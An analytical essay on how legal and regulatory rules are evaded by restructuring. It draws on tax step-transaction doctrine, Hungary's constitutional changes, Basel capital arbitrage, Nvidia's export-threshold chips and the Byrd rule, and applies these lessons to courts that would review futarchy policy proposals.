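It is stronger in cases like Gregory's, where a similar transaction was lawful, and for the government incentives that worried Eid. A legislature can reduce the unfairness by requiring the authorities to meet a high standard, as Britain does, so that honest disagreement favours the taxpayer. Or it can deny the tax benefit but impose no penalty the first time a court sees a new kind of scheme. The taxpayer then pays the tax due on the ordinary transaction, plus interest and fees.

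Fairness to the proposer matters less in futarchy, because a company whose policy a court rejects loses its fee and the reward it hoped for but isn't taxed or punished. Still, people may stop proposing useful policies if they can't tell which ones a court will allow.

### What substance would mean for a public policy

The American test would work very badly if a court applied it directly to policies. The proposal to withdraw services from the mountain valley would pass both halves of the test, because it changes the world a great deal and has a substantial purpose, which is to raise the metric.

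A closer equivalent would remove the part of the gain that comes from the harm, much as tax courts ignore the tax saving. Suppose the valley proposal adds 0.020 to the welfare score, with 0.001 from cheaper services and 0.019 from a mine that can open only if the residents are forced out. Only the 0.001 would count, so the proposal would fail, because Hanson's rule would require a gain of at least 0.01 with half-cent spreads. A policy that paid willing families to move would keep its gain, because the ban on eviction is not meant to prevent voluntary departures.

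An exchange could try to estimate the reduced gain with a decision market in which traders bet on what the score would be if the policy passed and the residents stayed. But traders would have little reason to study a situation they thought unlikely, because the exchange would probably cancel their bets.

This test also misses harm that is only a by-product. If a government closes polling stations to save money, it saves the same amount whether or not fewer people vote. A court would need to compare the results with those of a banned policy, as the Canadian judges did when they found the functional equivalent of control. Suppose the list forbids striking eligible voters off the register. Striking off 1,000 people would stop all of them from voting, closing their polling stations would stop 900, and moving one station across the road might stop five. The closures are plainly a substitute for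 the banned policy, unlike the move, but many proposals would fall between the two.

Under a double reasonableness test, the court would stop a proposal only if nobody could reasonably think it consistent with what the prohibition protects, so the ban on eviction would not block an ordinary rise in bus fares. Judges would still need to know what each prohibition protects. Legislators could state this beside each one, which would also help a court choose the right comparison when a scheme resembles both something allowed and something forbidden, as in Gregory's case.

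Tax courts can see what a completed scheme did and charge the tax that would have been due without it. A court reviewing policies could not restore a village after its school had closed and most of its families had left, so it would have to judge the valley proposal before it took effect, relying on forecasts of the harm.

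## Sequences of permitted measures with a prohibited combined effect

Harm can build up over many policies, none of them bad enough to stop. Suppose a court blocks any policy that cuts access to the vote by more than 2%, and legislators pass twenty that each cut it by exactly 2%. If each cut applies to what the earlier ones left, the share remaining after n policies is

0.98ⁿ,

which is about 67% after twenty policies and just under half after thirty-five. The court would have blocked a single bill that took the vote from a third of the electorate.

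Two policies can also cause harm together that neither causes alone. Suppose 100 of a village's 1,000 voters have no car. If the county closes the village polling station, they can take a bus to the next town to vote. If it cancels the bus instead, they can vote in the village. If it does both, they can't vote. A court that compares each proposal with the situation today will find no harm in either, but if it considers the second after the first has taken effect, it will find that the second stops 10% of voters from voting. Judging each policy under the conditions it will meet therefore helps, but it won't catch two proposals pending at the same time, or twenty losses that are each small enough to pass.

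### The step transaction doctrine

Tax courts have long experience of deciding when several steps are really one. Under the American step transaction doctrine, a court may tax a series of formally separate steps as a single transaction. Judges use three tests:

- **Binding commitment:** when the taxpayer took the first step, there was already a legal obligation to take the later ones.
- **End result:** the taxpayer intended from the start to reach a particular result, and the steps were parts of a plan for reaching it.
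- **Mutual interdependence:** the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

The tests can give different results. Suppose Anna bought land for $1 million and it is now worth $5 million. She transfers it to a new company in return for all the shares, and two months later sells 30% of them to an investor for $1.5 million. American law generally doesn't tax a transfer of property to a company in return for shares if the people who transfer the property own at least 80% of the company immediately afterwards.

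If the steps are separate, Anna owned 100% after the transfer and owes tax only on her $1.2 million gain from selling shares. If they are one transaction, she ended up with 70%, and her whole $4 million gain is taxable at once. Suppose also that Anna always meant to sell the 30% but had signed nothing before the transfer, and that she wanted a company anyway to limit her liability. At a tax rate of 20%, the results are:

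| Test | Are the steps one transaction? | Tax due now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding commitment | No, because no contract required the sale | $240,000 |
| End result | Yes, because she planned the sale from the start | $800,000 |
| Mutual interdependence | No, because the company was useful without the sale | $240,000 |

The binding commitment test is the most predictable and the easiest to avoid, since Anna only has to delay signing. The end result test can still apply if she delays, but it requires evidence of what she intended. The mutual interdependence test requires a judge to decide whether the company would have been worth setting up without the investor. In *True v. United States* (1999), the Tenth Circuit said that a series of steps has to satisfy only one of the tests, which would leave Anna with the larger tax bill.

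### Ramsay and Furniss

British judges developed a similar approach in the 1980s. In *Ramsay v. Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981), a farming company with a taxable gain bought a ready-made scheme that produced a profit on one asset and an almost equal loss on another. The company claimed the loss and argued that the profit was exempt. The House of Lords looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss.

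*Furniss v. Dawson* (1984) applied this approach to steps with lasting effects. The Dawson family wanted to sell their shares in two clothing companies. To postpone tax, they first exchanged the shares for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which sold the clothing companies to the buyer the same day. The Lords ruled that the family owed tax as if they had sold directly to the buyer, although no contract had bound the buyer when the exchange took place. Under Lord Brightman's test, the approach applies only to a preordained series of steps that includes at least one with no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax.

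The meaning of "preordained" was open to dispute. In *Craven v. White* (1988), the Lords declined by three votes to two to treat a share exchange and a later sale as a single transaction, because the sale was still uncertain when the exchange took place. This gave advisers a reason to build uncertainty into their schemes. A scheme involving the insurer Scottish Provident, which reached the Lords in 2004, included a small, deliberate risk that the steps would not go as planned. The judges ignored that risk and taxed the scheme as if the steps had been certain to go as planned.

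### Dividing a project

Developers can divide a project to avoid an environmental assessment. European Union law requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant effects, but it lets countries set size thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland set a threshold of 50 hectares for peat extraction, so three neighbours could each dig up 49 hectares of the same bog, 147 hectares in all, without an assessment.

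In *Commission v. Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken the law by setting thresholds based only on a project's size, ignoring its location and its cumulative effect with other projects. The court said that developers must not be able to defeat the law's purpose by splitting projects.

Ireland's threshold for new forests counted adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years. That would catch a company that applied for one field at a time, but not several owners who each planted a few fields. The tax tests wouldn't catch those owners either if they had no contract or common plan. The damage to the bog or hillside is the same whoever owns it, so the European court's concern with cumulative effects fits this problem better.

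### The Hungarian "Frankenstate"

After 2010, Hungary's government entrenched itself through a series of lawful changes. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the party-list vote that year and about two thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. Kim Lane Scheppele, who studies constitutions at Princeton University, called the result a "Frankenstate", meaning an abusive system assembled from parts that are reasonable in other democracies. She argued in *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism* (2013) that such a state can satisfy every item on a checklist of democratic institutions, because the damage comes from how the institutions combine.

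A simple example is how Fidesz passed its new constitution. A clause in the old one required four fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a replacement. Fidesz didn't have four fifths, but a two-thirds vote could amend any clause, including this one. Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* describes how the party removed the clause and then passed a new constitution with its own votes.

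Of the American tax tests, the binding commitment test would treat the two votes as separate. The mutual interdependence test would probably treat them as one, since there was little point in deleting the clause except to make way for a new constitution. The end result test would also treat them as one if someone could prove that Fidesz had planned both votes from the start.

The party made several changes to the courts at about the same time. It expanded the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and arranged to choose new judges without other parties' votes. It lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges, which removed many senior ones, and let the head of a new judicial office move any case to any court. Each change to the ordinary courts had a respectable explanation, such as modernisation or reducing backlogs. Together, the changes let the party replace court leaders and influence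 who heard sensitive cases. After the EU's Court of Justice found the lower retirement age unlawful, the government gave the judges their jobs back, but not their leadership posts.

### How the election rules worked together

The new election rules are easier to assess because their effects show up in seats. Scheppele (2022), in *How Viktor Orbán Wins*, describes several of them:

- Single-member districts ranged from about 60,000 to 90,000 voters, and the larger ones were mostly in opposition areas.
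- The candidate with the most votes won a district outright, without a run-off.
- A party needed 5% of the national vote to win list seats, but an alliance of two needed 10% and a larger alliance needed 15%.
- Ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries could become citizens and vote for party lists by post.
- Winning parties received extra list votes, a system called winner compensation.

Even before Hungary introduced winner compensation, it added a losing candidate's votes to their party's list, which partly made up for the defeat. Suppose party X beats party Y in a district by 400 votes to 200. Under the old system, Y's list receives 200 extra votes and X's receives none. Under winner compensation, X's list also receives the 199 votes its candidate didn't need to win, so Y's advantage from the transfer falls from 200 votes to one.

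With run-offs abolished, a divided opposition could lose districts where most people had voted against Fidesz. The opposition parties could avoid this by forming an alliance, but then they faced the higher national threshold. If they kept separate lists, each had to run candidates in at least 27 districts, where they would compete with one another. Fidesz raised that number to 71 in 2020, before the opposition parties united for the 2022 election.

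In 2014, Fidesz won 45% of the vote, 91% of the districts and 133 of the 199 seats, exactly the number it needed to amend the constitution. Scheppele estimates that winner compensation was worth six of these seats and the votes from neighbouring countries about one. If either rule had been absent, Fidesz would probably have fallen short, so dividing the blame for the supermajority between them would be rather arbitrary.

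### The government's reply

The government replied that other countries had similar rules. Several EU members, for example, have a single-chamber parliament. Germany tolerated unequal districts, and Scheppele traces winner compensation to Italy. Slides from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2018) compare the end of run-offs with British practice. The government also abolished the right to challenge a law in the Constitutional Court without being personally affected by it, a right no other European country had.

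The Venice Commission, an advisory body on constitutional law, criticised how quickly and secretly Fidesz had written the constitution but asked for only modest changes to its content. Hungary had abolished a right to challenge laws, and the Commission agreed that no general European standard required that right.

Precedents of this kind show that a rule can work acceptably in one country, but not that it will work in Hungary. Germany also has unequal districts, but its allocation of list seats makes the overall result roughly proportional. Hungary copied the inequality without the correction and added a bonus for the winner. Still, the government had a point, because every constitution is an unusual mixture and a court cannot apply "monstrous combination" as a test. Scheppele's seat estimates are more useful to a court, since they show what the combination did.

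### Hungary in 2026

Scheppele predicted in 2022 that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely if he kept control of the election rules. In April 2026, Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won 141 of the 199 seats, according to ECPS's *Explaining Hungary's Paradox*. Magyar had campaigned heavily in the countryside, where districts had fewer voters. Scheppele explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026) that the rules then gave Magyar the large bonus in seats that they had given Orbán.

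*Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes another obstacle left by the old system, a budget trap. Parliament must pass a budget by 31 March each year, or the president may dissolve it. A three-member Fiscal Council must consent to the budget, and Orbán's government had appointed all three members, with terms ending in 2029, 2031 and 2034. Two of them could block a budget just before the deadline and let a president loyal to Fidesz call an election. Budget deadlines and fiscal councils are both common, and neither looks dangerous by itself.

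The new majority has used its power to amend the constitution. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past service, which OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) says effectively bars Orbán from returning. On 13 July it passed a much larger amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the vote. Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports that this amendment also limits members of parliament to 12 years and makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70. Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reports that President Tamás Sulyok signed it, ending his own mandate. The published draft had parliament choose his successor, so the budget trap would now work only if a president elected by Tisza's majority cooperated.

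Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objects that the government allowed only five days for public comment and could have used the existing impeachment procedure. It also compares the new retirement age, which would remove the Constitutional Court's president, with the one Fidesz used against judges. Scheppele told Gultasli, in *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, that Orbán had left no lawful way around his appointees, so Magyar would have to "break the law to make the law". She is encouraged that some of the changes also limit Magyar, including the eight-year rule and a cut in the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority to amend.

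In December the government published a bill on how to prepare a new constitution. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, reports that the public can comment until 15 January and that Magyar expects the work to take about a year. Magyar also plans to change the election law before the next election. A 40-member body would advise on the constitution. The governing party would nominate 10 of its members and the parliamentary opposition 6. But Gábor (2026), in *Így készül az új alkotmány*, notes that the body could not make decisions and that the government would write the final text.

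### A budget for total harm

One way to control a sequence of measures is to limit their total harm. If the limit were a 10% loss of access to the vote, five successive cuts of 2% would be allowed, since they would leave 90.4% of the original access, but a sixth would exceed the limit. In areas with clean air, American law similarly limits how far certain pollutants may rise above a baseline, and each new factory uses up part of the allowance.

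The choice of baseline matters. If officials reset it whenever the allowance ran out, three rounds of 10% would reduce access to 73% of its original level. But a baseline that is never reset might protect a bad starting point, such as a voter register that already excluded most Black citizens. In Hungary, removing the president looks like a loss of independence compared with early 2026, but it could count as a repair compared with 2009.

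Unrelated proposers would also have to share the allowance. If it went to whoever applied first, proposers would have a reason to rush, and a trivial policy could use up what a valuable one needed later. An auction would give the allowance to those who valued it most, but it would let them buy the right to reduce other people's access to the vote.

Officials would do better to measure access directly than to add up forecasts for each policy. A forecast might miss a 2% loss, but direct measurement should detect a total loss of a third. It would also capture the combined effect of closing the polling station and cancelling the bus, though only after people had lost access.

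### Look-back periods

Under a look-back period, only recent measures count. British inheritance tax, for example, generally counts gifts to individuals if the giver dies within seven years. This avoids relying on decades of old records, but it lets small losses add up over a longer time. If a court allows a loss of up to 5% in any three years, legislators can make two cuts of 2% every three years. After twenty cuts, in less than thirty years, 67% of the original access would remain. People can also time measures around the window, as they do with sunset clauses in budget bills.

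The court must also decide whose measures to count. If it counts only those from the same proposer, a mining company can propose each measure through a new subsidiary. If it counts everyone's, it may reject the last proposer's policy because of harm that others caused.

### Reviewing linked measures together

A court could instead review linked measures as one policy. This needs no running total, and it suits a planned sequence like Fidesz's two votes on the constitution. But the link is hard to show. According to Scheppele, Fidesz divided its legal plans among many private law firms before 2010, so even the lawyers may not have known the overall plan.

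In futarchy, market prices could provide some evidence that separate proposals belong to one plan. Suppose the mining company splits its plan for the valley into separate proposals and begins by closing the school. The savings from the closure alone would raise the welfare score by 0.0003, far below the 0.01 lead needed for approval. But if traders think the closure makes the mine 60 percentage points more likely, and the mine would raise the score by 0.019, they add 0.0114 to the closure's expected effect. The total is then 0.0117, and the proposal passes. A court could ask why traders expect so much from closing a small school, and then review the school and the mine together.

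Prices would help much less if twenty unrelated companies each proposed a policy that was profitable by itself. The policies would share no plan, so a court would need a limit on total harm to stop the last one. The court would also need to stay independent throughout the sequence. Early on, Fidesz changed how Hungary's parliament chose constitutional judges, which left the Constitutional Court less able to stop later measures.

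## Designing to a threshold: bank capital rules and chip export controls

Many prohibitions depend on a number, such as a cap on lost access to the vote or a minimum size for a peat works, so people know exactly how far they can go. Banks avoided capital rules by writing guarantees that lasted just under a year, and the American chip designer Nvidia kept selling to China by making chips just under the export limits.

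### When restructuring pays

Lawyers call this kind of planning regulatory arbitrage. *Regulatory Arbitrage*, a Texas Law Review article by the law professor Victor Fleischer, sets out a theory of it. According to the abstract, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), parties use a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment to restructure the deal and lower its regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics".

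Restructuring pays only if it saves more than it costs. Fleischer's theory includes four kinds of cost:

- **Transaction costs:** the parties pay lawyers and bankers, and may have to accept terms they would not otherwise want.
- **Opacity costs:** investors find a complicated structure harder to understand, so they may pay less for it.
- **Agency costs:** the new structure may give managers or business partners more freedom to act against the owners' interests.
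- **Information costs:** each party has to learn the rules and check that the others can keep their promises.

In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Elizabeth Pollman writes that Fleischer also discusses legal, professional, ethical and political constraints. For example, a law firm might refuse to approve a profitable deal that would damage its reputation.

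In ordinary arbitrage, competing traders buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive, which brings the two prices together. Partnoy (2019) points out in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage leaves the difference in regulatory cost in place. However many short guarantees banks write, the capital charge on them stays the same until a regulator changes it.

### A guarantee that lasted 364 days

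A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 1988) published the first international rules on how much capital a bank needs, known as Basel I. The requirement for a loan or a promise to lend was

amount × conversion factor × risk weight × 8%.

Loans to private companies had a risk weight of 100%. The conversion factor was 100% for money already lent, 50% for an undrawn commitment with an original maturity of over one year, and zero for a shorter one. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan, $4 million for a two-year commitment to lend the same amount, and none for a 364-day commitment.

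As a result, banks could offer 364-day credit lines very cheaply. Treasury & Risk's *A Little Basel Changes the Taste* (2005) reports that banks used the lines as loss leaders to attract large corporate customers.

The exemption was also useful for keeping assets off a bank's balance sheet. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied separate companies called conduits, which worked like this:

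1. A bank set up a conduit to buy loans and securities, typically with three to five years left to run.
2. The conduit paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a form of debt that usually fell due within 30 days.
3. As each batch of paper fell due, the conduit sold more to repay it.
4. If the conduit could not sell more, the bank had to pay the investors.

A full guarantee against credit losses would have required as much capital as a loan. Most banks instead gave a liquidity guarantee, which applied only while the conduit's assets were not in default. They usually defined default as a downgrade below investment grade, or as late payments above a fixed level. Ratings and late payments changed slowly and the conduit's paper fell due quickly, so investors could almost always collect their money before the guarantee lapsed. The bank bore nearly all the credit risk, but regulators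 treated it as bearing none, and they required no capital for such guarantees if they ran for a year or less.

The market grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it was larger than the market for US Treasury bills. Liquidity guarantees covered 61% of the paper at the start of 2007, and full credit guarantees covered 13%.

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Investors began refusing to buy new paper, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got their money back, as did the holders of 97.5% of all the paper. Nobody published the losses on the underlying assets, but if they were 5% to 15%, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors only about $2 billion to $5 billion. On 17 August the German bank Sachsen Landesbank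 became the first to need a rescue. It would have needed 80% more capital if its conduit assets had been on its balance sheet.

Acharya and colleagues give good evidence that saving capital was an important motive for sponsoring conduits. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for other assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Elsewhere, banks with less equity relative to their assets used liquidity guarantees more, but not credit guarantees, which saved no capital. Conduit profits also suggest this motive. Holding full capital would have cost a bank about 0.4% of the assets a year, while the few banks that published figures earned about 0.1%, so they would have lost money without the exemption.

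### Repairing the capital rules

American accounting officials acted first. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debt in similar vehicles, they told banks to bring many conduits back onto their balance sheets. The test was largely about who bore most of a conduit's expected losses. Defaults had been rare, so the expected loss was tiny, and a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling that loss to an outsider through notes worth about 0.1% of the assets, or $10 million for a $10 billion conduit. The bank still bore the much larger losses of a crisis.

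In July 2004 the bank regulators changed the conversion factor for short liquidity guarantees to 10%. OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004) accepts that a liquidity guarantee exposes a bank to credit risk whatever its length. The agencies had proposed 20% for short guarantees, but commenters called this too high in seven of the 13 letters received. The factor for longer guarantees stayed at 50%. The agencies also made permanent an exemption that kept conduit assets out of the main capital calculation, even when accounting rules put them on the balance sheet.

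The profit estimates suggest that neither figure was high enough to make a typical conduit unprofitable. If full capital cost 0.4% of the assets a year, a 10% factor cost 0.04% and a 20% factor cost 0.08%, both less than the 0.1% a bank earned. The factor would have had to exceed 25%. The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes a 100% risk weight and the agencies gave the safest securities a weight of 20%. But the market for paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees did keep growing, from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

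In 2009, after the crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision raised the factor for these guarantees to 50%, whatever their length. In 2010, American regulators ended the exemption for conduit assets. A Basel standard that took effect in 2018 raised the factor to 100%.

Ordinary corporate credit lines kept their 364-day advantage for longer. Clifford Chance's *Implementing Basel 3 final (EU, UK and US)* (2026) describes new rules that finally treat short and long lines alike. For an undrawn line of $100 million to a company with a 100% risk weight, the capital requirements are:

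| Type of line | Basel I | Before the latest reform | Latest reform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over one year | $4 million | $4 million | $3.2 million |
| One year or less | None | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Bank may cancel at any time | None | None | $0.8 million |

The European Union has applied the new figures since January 2025, but lines the bank may cancel at any time need no capital there until 2030. Britain will follow in January 2027. American regulators proposed similar rules in March 2026 but have set no date. Where the old rules remain, a difference of a few days in a line's maturity still matters. Mondaq's *Implications of an Early Extension of a 364 Day Credit Facility* suggests that lenders who extend a line early should set it to mature 364 days after the extension takes effect.

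The reform removes the reason to choose a 364-day term over a 366-day one, but leaves a large difference in capital requirements between credit lines that a bank may cancel at will and those it may not. Banks now have a reason to reserve a right to cancel that their customers don't expect them to use.

### Chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The American government wants to limit China's ability to build advanced AI, particularly for military use. In October 2022 it began to require licences to export chips that reached two thresholds. One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operand. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second,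 for a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

A chip needed a licence under this rule only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering either figure. Its A800 had the same processing score as the A100 but a data speed of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, after officials had warned it in August that the A100 would need a licence. In March 2023 it confirmed that it had made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800.

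In October 2023 the government dropped the data-speed threshold, so a processing score of 4,800 alone required a licence. It also set lower limits for chips with high processing power per square millimetre, to stop companies from splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit for its density of about 2.9 points per square millimetre. At a density of 3.2, the limit would have been 1,600.

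| Limit | Chip for China | Its figures | Time from limit to chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022: score of 4,800 and data speed of 600 | A800 | 4,992 and 400 | 1 month |
| The same | H800 | About 15,800 and 400 | 5 months |
| October 2023: score of 2,400 at the H20's density | H20 | 2,368 | 1 month to first reports, longer to first sales |

In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled Chinese AI, she would control it "the very next day". The government did not restrict Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, under a new president, when it required a licence for that chip and any other that matched its memory or data speed. For about 25 of the 30 months since the first rule, China had been able to buy a chip designed to fit the limits.

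*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that three months later the government told Nvidia it could resume H20 sales. In January 2026 the government went much further, agreeing to consider licences case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, almost seven times as much as the H20, and AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900. Both chips were already on sale, so officials seem to have fitted this threshold to the products.

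Approval now depends on how officials use their discretion. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, although the Defense Department lists Tencent as having ties to the Chinese military. The Commerce Department says the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements, but The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster.

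Chip buyers could also avoid the controls without a new chip. They may have been able to buy through a subsidiary outside China. On 31 May 2026 officials confirmed that such a sale needs a licence if the ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, though Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the gap had ever existed. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad.

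On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to curb Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes the rule as aimed at data centres in third countries. Exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect in 90 days and covers centres that provide "significant computing power", so companies may next design around the amount of computing power.

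### Certainty and cheap checking

Thresholds have the advantage of being easy to check. Nvidia could calculate a chip's score before spending money on production, and a customs officer could check it from a data sheet. If a bank supervisor had 50,000 credit lines to review, spending a minute checking each end date would take about 830 hours. Spending four hours assessing the actual risk of each would take 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people.

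A fixed threshold also protects a decision from pressure, because nobody can rush staff into finding that a score of 15,800 is below the limit of 4,800. The H200 approvals show that officials who may look beyond the threshold can be more lenient than it was, which matters when choosing between precise rules and broad standards.

The main drawback of a threshold is that the requirement changes suddenly when it is crossed. Under Basel I, shortening a $100 million commitment from 366 days to 364 released $4 million of capital. If capital costs 5% a year more than debt, this saved the bank $200,000 a year. If the requirement had instead risen evenly, from nothing for a commitment ending immediately to $4 million for a two-year commitment, cutting two days would have released about $11,000 of capital. The bank would have saved about $550 a year, which might have been less than the legal fees for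 making the change.

A gradual scale removes the reward for tiny changes near the threshold, but it doesn't help if the number is a poor measure of the harm. If required capital rose gradually with a guarantee's length, a bank could still renew a 30-day guarantee every month. It would need very little capital despite being exposed all the time.

Adding a second measure may make a redesign harder, depending on how the rule is written. The chip rule required a licence only if a chip reached both thresholds, which made evasion easier. If reaching either one had been enough, the A800 would have needed a licence from the start. American banks also faced a separate limit on total borrowing, which ignored risk weights, but they avoided that too by using notes to keep conduits off their balance sheets.

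### Redesigns that do what the rule wanted

Staying just below a limit is not by itself evidence of evasion. If a country bans cars that emit more than 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, a manufacturer that cuts a model's emissions from 105 grams to 99 has designed to the threshold as deliberately as Nvidia did, but the rule has worked.

One way to tell whether a redesign defeats a threshold's purpose is to compare the product with an ordinary one that has the same figure. Regulators choose a threshold with ordinary products in mind, and a redesign defeats its purpose if it does much more harm than those products do. A car that really emits 99 grams is no worse than any other car that emits 99 grams. Nvidia's older V100, which people had bought for years with no export limit in mind, exchanged data at 300 gigabytes per second and had a processing score of about 2,000. The A800 exchanged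 data only slightly faster but had two and a half times the score. Data speed had been a reasonable sign of a chip's overall power until Nvidia changed it separately from processing power.

The H800 is the clearest example of the chip export controls failing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of them to train its V3 model. The model, released in December 2024, performed close to the best American models of the time.

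The H20 is harder to judge. It had only about 15% of the H100's processing score, a serious disadvantage for training large models. But its memory was about a fifth faster, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The October 2023 limit therefore achieved much of its purpose if that purpose was to slow the training of Chinese models, but far less if it was to limit China's use of AI.

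The 364-day guarantee exposed the bank to more risk than an ordinary short credit line. An ordinary line might help a shop buy its Christmas stock, and the bank can then decline to renew it. A conduit held assets for several years, so it needed a guarantee throughout. Its short-term debt also fell due so often that in a panic the bank would have to pay long before the 364 days were over.

Partnoy suggests asking instead whether the people using the favourable treatment reasonably believe they deserve it. The shop's bank could say yes, but a bank that had defined default so that it would almost never come in time would struggle to say so. A regulator could apply this test without measuring the harm, but would need evidence of what people believed, which can be as hard to find as evidence of purpose.

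### Thresholds on a prohibited list

Suppose a country governed by futarchy bans any policy that would make more than 500 people leave their homes, and the mountain valley has 900 residents. A mining company might plan a smaller mine that displaces 499. This reduces the harm by almost half, so the ban has achieved something, even if the legislators had hoped for more. If the ban counts only departures within a year, the company might instead keep the original mine and delay some of the cuts to services, so that 499 people leave in the first year and 401 in the second.

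As with look-back periods, a longer window would catch the second plan, but officials would then have to forecast further ahead.

Most of the costs Fleischer describes would do little to discourage the company. Nvidia had to give up performance and manufacture a new chip, but someone drafting a policy can change a date or a number at almost no expense. Opacity might be a stronger deterrent, since traders who can't work out what a complicated proposal would do may be unwilling to bet that it raises the metric, but they can easily understand a one-year delay in closing a school.

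## Budget bills written to satisfy the US Senate's Byrd rule

Changing a date can also get a tax cut through the US Senate. Most bills there need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, but a budget bill can pass by a simple majority if it stays within a cost limit and avoids the kinds of provision that the Byrd rule forbids. An official agency estimates the cost, and opponents can challenge any line of the bill. Futarchy would need much the same parts: proposals, a score, a list of prohibitions and someone to object. The main difference is that senators don't try to raise the score. They start with the policies they want and look for versions that fit the limit and the list.

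### Reconciliation and the six tests

Congress created this procedure, called reconciliation, in 1974 to bring taxes and spending into line with its budget plans. The two chambers first pass a budget resolution, which sets how far committees may change spending, revenue or the deficit, now usually over ten years. The committees' proposals then go into a single bill. The Senate can debate it for only 20 hours, so a minority can't delay it indefinitely.

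The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, scores the bill by comparing it with a baseline, which is a forecast of spending and revenue if nothing passes. If the government would collect $5 trillion next year without the bill and $4.9 trillion with it, the bill costs $100 billion that year.

A bill that needs only a simple majority attracts policies that could never get 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) recounts that in 1985 Senator Robert Byrd complained of 122 unrelated items in one such bill. He wanted to keep reconciliation for the budget and leave everything else to the Senate's normal debates. Senators adopted his rule by 96 votes to 0, and Congress made it permanent in 1990. A provision breaks the rule if:

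- it changes neither spending nor revenue, nor the terms on which the government spends or collects money;
- it raises spending or cuts revenue when the committee responsible has missed its target in the budget resolution;
- it lies outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it;
- its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects;
- it adds to the deficit in any year after the period the bill covers, and savings elsewhere in the same part of the bill don't make up for it;
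- it changes Social Security, the federal pension system.

Officials can apply most of these tests with a calculator or a list of committee responsibilities, but the fourth needs judgement, because even a large effect on the budget can be incidental if the policy is mainly about something else. In 2021 Democrats tried to use reconciliation to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour. CBO estimated that this would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, but the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, advised that it broke the Byrd rule.

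The first test applies even to trivial items. In 2017 opponents used it to strike out the title "Tax Cuts and Jobs Act", because a name has no budgetary effect. According to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), the opening lines of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained its name, were also struck out.

### Tax cuts with an expiry date

A permanent tax cut usually fails the fifth test because it reduces revenue in every later year, but one that expires within the ten years can pass.

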